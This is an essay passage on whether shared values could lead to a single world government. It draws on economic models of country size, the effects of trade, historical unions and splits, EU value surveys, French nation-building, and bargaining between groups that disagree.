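In their model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A person's place on the line represents both where she lives and what she wants from government. Each state has one government, which costs *k* however many people it serves, and its residents share that cost equally. Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, gives the satisfaction of a person at distance *d* from her government as

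*g*(1 − *ad*) + income − tax

Here *g* is the value of a government that suits her perfectly, and *a* is the rate at which that value falls with distance. She therefore loses *gad* when her government is at distance *d* from the one she wants.

If there are *N* states of equal size, each covers 1/*N* of the line and has its government in the middle. Its residents are 1/(4*N*) away from the government on average. A share 1/*N* of the world's people pays for each government, so the tax is *k* ÷ (1/*N*), or *kN*. The average person's total cost is

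*ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*

More states mean a better fit and higher taxes. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the efficient number of states:

*N* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

Convergence of values would reduce *ga*, the cost of disagreement. The number of states depends on the square root of *ga*, so it falls much more slowly than disagreement does. In the table, *k* is 1.

| Cost of disagreement (*ga*) | Fall from 400 | Efficient number of states |
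|---|---|---|
| 400 | | 10 |
| 100 | 75% | 5 |
| 16 | 96% | 2 |
| Below 8 | More than 98% | 1 |

The last row comes from comparing the average person's loss under one state, *ga*/4 + 1, with the loss under two, *ga*/8 + 2. The two are equal when *ga* is 8. In a world that starts with ten states, disagreement would have to fall by 98% before a single state suited people best. Surveys of national values show no fall in disagreement since 1981.

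A rise in *k* would have the same effect as a fall in *ga*. One state is efficient when *ga* is below 8*k*, so with *ga* at 400, the fixed cost of government would have to rise fiftyfold for one state to be efficient. This is a rough version of Bostrom's suggestion that people might come to support a singleton because global problems grow more pressing. For example, if every state had to pay for its own defence against engineered pandemics, sharing the cost would become more attractive even if nobody's values had changed.

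People would vote for more states than is efficient. In a world of *N* states, someone who lives at a border is 1/(2*N*) from her government, twice as far as the average person, but pays the same tax. Her costs are lowest when *N* is √(*ga*/2*k*), which Alesina and Spolaore find is the number a democratic world would settle on. With *ga* at 400 and *k* at 1, that is about 14 states, four more than the efficient number.

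Other economists doubt this last result. In a review for the Independent Institute, David Friedman points out that assuming the cost of distance rises more steeply the further away people are can reverse it. A few people at the edge would then suffer badly under a distant government and lack the votes to leave. When Radax let people cluster along the line, he found that the original result was the exception. The numbers in the table also depend on where people live, so they are best read as illustrating how much convergence a world state might need.

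The model is more favourable to a world authority with few powers, since *ga* covers only what that government provides. People who disagree about schools may want much the same protection from asteroids. But Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, list defence, foreign policy, money and redistribution between regions among matters a country can't leave to its provinces. A single world decision-maker would need some of the same powers.

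### Why trade keeps small states alive

Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg count 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002, and they attribute much of the increase to trade. When tariffs are high, a firm in a small country has few customers, so the country's people gain a lot from belonging to a larger one. Under free trade, the firm can sell to the whole world. Luxembourg had fewer than 500,000 people in 2000 and was the richest country in the world. Their paper *Economic integration and political disintegration* (2000) concludes that even quite small cultural groups can benefit from having their own state when markets are open. The trade that puts the same goods in every shop therefore also removes one of the main reasons to share a government.

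The number of states used to fall as trade grew. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) reports that international trade grew from about 2% of world output in 1820 to 8% a century later, while the number of sovereign states fell from 125 to 54. After 1945 trade grew again, to more than 20% of output by 2010, but the number of states rose to more than 190.

Gancia and colleagues explain both periods by the cost of borders. As transport gets cheaper, borders block more trade that would otherwise be worthwhile. At first the cheapest remedy is to make countries bigger, and great powers may gain from doing so by conquest. As markets keep growing, large states suit their varied peoples less well, and a second level of government becomes worth its cost. Small states then run their own schools and welfare systems, while an international union regulates the market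 they share. Historical data fit this explanation fairly well. Between 1870 and the Second World War, growth in a country's trade predicted territorial gains, but after the war it did not.

Under this theory, the world could end up with a common authority over trade, because people want much the same thing from trade, and separate governments for nearly everything else. This is a plausible route to more common rules but not to a singleton, since such an authority would have no army and would leave most taxes to its members. The theory also implies that states have less reason to remain small if others close their markets, as several governments have begun to do. Its account of the nineteenth century suggests that these states may then try conquest before union.

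### Shared cultures that split and mixed ones that held

Few peoples have had more in common at independence than those of mainland Spanish America. They shared a religion, three centuries of Spanish law and, at least among the people who governed, a language. Simón Bolívar hoped to unite them, but his own republic of Gran Colombia lasted only from 1819 to 1831 before breaking up into Venezuela, Ecuador and what is now Colombia. A federation in Central America split into five countries soon afterwards. Each region's leading families had their own capital and officials, and saw little reason to take orders from a government weeks' travel away. Portuguese America had similar distances but stayed united as Brazil. One difference is that the Portuguese court had fled to Rio de Janeiro in 1808, so Brazil already had a working central government at independence.

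The United Arab Republic also had the advantage of popular enthusiasm. Egypt and Syria shared a written language and a majority religion, and many people in both believed that the Arabs were one nation. Syrian leaders asked for the union, which began in February 1958. President Nasser of Egypt then abolished Syria's political parties, and Egyptians took many of the most important posts. In September 1961 Syrian officers seized Damascus and declared independence. Many of them still wanted Arab unity, but they had not agreed on who would run it.

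Switzerland and India have stayed united without a common culture. The Swiss speak four national languages and were long divided between Catholics and Protestants. India recognises 22 languages in its constitution and has large religious minorities. Both countries gave their regions a good deal of self-government. India redrew its states along language lines from 1956 onwards, and kept English in official use alongside Hindi after deadly protests in the south in 1965.

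Neither Switzerland nor India was united entirely peacefully. In 1847 the Swiss majority defeated an alliance of Catholic cantons in a war that lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The federal constitution followed a year later. India inherited its central government from a colonial power, lost Pakistan in a bloody partition, and sent its army to take over the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948.

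Germany is the best-known case of a shared culture that did end in union. By 1848 Germans had a common literature, most of their states belonged to a customs union, and an elected parliament in Frankfurt was drafting a constitution for the whole nation. The parliament offered the crown to the king of Prussia, but he refused to accept it from an elected body. Unification came two decades later, after Prussia had gone to war with Denmark, Austria and France. Hanover and several other German states fought on Austria's side in 1866, and Prussia annexed Hanover that year. The southern states joined by treaty during the war with France. Austria's Germans had the same language and literature but stayed outside the union.

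The shared culture probably did help, since German nationalists would hardly have welcomed unification so warmly without it. But Germans had shared that culture for generations without forming a single state, and the last step took military force. A handful of cases can't show how much culture usually matters, but they do show that a union can fail with a common culture and survive without one.

### The closest test: the European Union

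Of these, the European Union comes closest to the convergence route. Its members joined by consent, and its founders expected a shared market and institutions to bring their peoples closer together.

In *A community of shared values?*, Akaliyski, Welzel and Hien (2021) used surveys from about 1990 to 2020 to measure support for seven values that the EU officially promotes, including personal freedom, gender equality and liberal democracy. People in the member states support these values strongly, and their support has grown, fastest in Protestant countries, followed by Catholic, formerly communist and Orthodox ones. Eastern European countries outside the EU differ clearly from the member states, especially on personal freedom and the position of women.

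Whether the gaps between members have closed depends on the survey questions and the years studied. Akaliyski and colleagues cite earlier work that found members converged on emancipative values until about 2008. They also cite van Houwelingen, Iedema and Dekker, who followed three attitudes from 2002 to 2016. Europeans moved apart on homosexuality and immigration, and converged only on Euroscepticism, which had grown. That convergence makes a common government less likely.

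In *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017) studied Norway and the 15 pre-2004 EU members over the period 1980 to 2009. Poorer countries caught up economically, especially before the late 1990s, but Europeans drifted slightly apart culturally on matters such as trust, religion, gender roles and the role of the state. For example, both north and south became less religious, but the north did so faster.

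These national differences are small beside those within countries, where variation was about ten times as large. If views follow a bell curve, a random person from the more religious of two typical countries will be more religious than a random person from the other only about 62% of the time. Careless or mistaken answers inflate the variation within countries, but Alesina and colleagues calculate that such errors would have to make up about nine-tenths of it for the true variation within countries to be as small as the variation between them.

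The average cultural distance between people in different EU countries was also roughly the same as between people in different US states. In the terms of Alesina and Spolaore's model, a European state would serve a population hardly more varied than that of France or Italy, and it could spread its fixed costs over far more taxpayers. In 2016, 80% of Europeans wanted more decisions about fighting terrorism to be made at the European level, and 77% wanted the same for protecting the environment.

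Yet the EU's members have not formed a state. Alesina and colleagues blame "the heritage of nationalism", kept alive by different languages and memories of war. The average share of people who were proud of their nationality rose from 37% in the early 1980s to almost 50% in 2008–09. People can be proud of their nationality without wanting a separate national government, and other surveys found little change in nationalism after 1995. But something other than a difference in values must be preventing a political union, and national identity is the obvious candidate. It would also explain why Norwegian voters have twice refused to join the EU, even though Akaliyski and colleagues regard Norwegians as culturally close to its founding members.

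Institutions give these identities more weight. Alesina and colleagues argue that when national leaders bargain in the European Council, each has to claim victory at home. Small differences in opinion then become contests between nations. If a German and a Greek disagree about pensions, their governments can take up the dispute, whereas two Bavarians would vote for different parties.

Perceived similarity may matter more for political union than actual similarity. INVENT's *Perceptions of shared European culture increase the support for the European Union* uses a 2021 survey in nine countries to link belief in a shared culture with support for the EU. But a single survey can't show which causes the other, and people who already like the EU may be more inclined to see a common culture.

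The EU is also far from a singleton, even within its own territory. It has no army, its budget is only about 1% of its members' income, and a member can leave by giving notice, as Britain did. Western Europe is rich, democratic and less varied than the world as a whole, yet seven decades of integration have brought its peoples only this far. Shared values alone are therefore unlikely to unite humanity more closely.

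### States that made their own common culture

Shared values may be a result of political union rather than its cause. Akaliyski and colleagues cite a study in which support for democratic values in EU countries rose with each year of membership. The EU requires candidates to adopt its whole body of law before they join, and it can punish members that break its basic principles. But its members have also been growing richer and safer, which might have changed their values anyway.

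Older states show more clearly that political union can come before a common culture, because their governments set out to create the culture they lacked. France had been one kingdom for centuries when, in 1794, the Abbé Grégoire told its revolutionary assembly that at least six million people, over a fifth of the population, did not know French, and that as many again could barely hold a conversation in it. He wanted to wipe out the regional languages. In 1863 officials still recorded no French speakers in about a quarter of the country's communes.

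France made primary school free and compulsory through laws of 1881 and 1882, and teachers taught in French. In Brittany and the south, a teacher might hang a wooden clog or other token around the neck of a child caught speaking the local language. The child could get rid of it by catching a classmate doing the same. Military service then mixed young men from every region. By the First World War most people could speak French, and a Breton farmer was much more likely than his grandfather to think of himself as French.

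Force does not explain all of this. Many parents wanted their children to learn French because a boy who spoke it could get a job on the railways or in the post office. But those jobs, like the compulsory schools, depended on a state that already existed. Hanson similarly describes nation-builders forcing villages into national cultures. If most common cultures arose this way, they are poor evidence that a common culture produces a common government.

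A government that changes people's culture does not always win their loyalty. By 1911, after centuries of British rule in which English had been the language of the courts, the schools and most good jobs, only about 13% of people in Ireland could speak Irish. Yet most of Ireland, whose leaders argued for independence largely in English, left the United Kingdom in 1922 after a guerrilla war.

A world authority would face a harder task than nineteenth-century France because it would have to win consent before it controlled any schools. The EU has a similar problem, since its members control their own education systems. Alesina and colleagues suggest teaching more about Europe in schools and widening the Erasmus exchange programme, which mainly serves university students. In the evidence they cite, however, exchanges seem to have had little effect on European identity, probably because the students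 who go are already keen on Europe. English, football and American films have spread without a world government, so some convergence doesn't need one. But this convergence has changed what people enjoy and how they communicate much more than whom they are willing to be governed by.

### Joining without agreeing

Groups that expect to go on disagreeing can still gain by making a deal, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargains than in moral agreement. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, including the suffering of animals, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. Suppose the two groups are fighting for control of the future, with an even chance of winning, and each values victory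 at 100 and defeat at 0. Fighting then has an expected value of 50 for each group.

The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those that ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and keeping some of every species. Each side might value this at 60. Both would be better off than if they had fought, without either changing its mind, because each gives up what matters less to it.

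Tomasik expects the shares in such a deal to follow each side's chance of winning a fight. A group with little power would get little, however many members it had. This would disappoint people in poor, populous countries, who are among the strongest supporters of world government in opinion polls and may well be hoping for one vote per person, but it would give great powers less reason to stay away.

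Some groups would rather gamble on getting everything than compromise. If a group's satisfaction rises with the square of the resources it controls, an even chance of controlling all resources *M* is worth *M*²/2 to it, while a guaranteed half is worth *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare. Sacred values are a more common obstacle to compromise. People who regard a piece of land as holy often become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money for it, though they may do so if the other side also gives up something it holds sacred. Bargains can also fail because each side overestimates its own strength.

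Countries may find a bargain harder to keep than to reach. Assadi imagines two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources 60-40. But once the stronger country controls 60% of the resources, it can use them to demand more, so the weaker one may prefer to fight immediately. A common authority could enforce the original division, but the countries would have to trust each other enough to set it up.

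Assadi mentions some ways around this. Each country could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement, or the two countries could jointly build machines that enforce it. Rivals would have to check such machines very carefully. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software that looked trustworthy but allowed cheating in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

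The United States began with a bargain of this kind. In 1787 delegates from the large states wanted seats in Congress to depend on population, and those from the small states wanted equal numbers. They settled on one chamber of each type. They also disagreed about slavery, and compromised by counting three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats and letting the import of slaves continue until at least 1808. No army forced the states to ratify, although the last, Rhode Island, did so only after Congress had begun to consider cutting off its trade. The bargain held for some seventy years while North and South moved further apart on slavery. The delegates had not written into the Constitution whether a state could leave, and Americans settled that question in a war that killed around 700,000 people.
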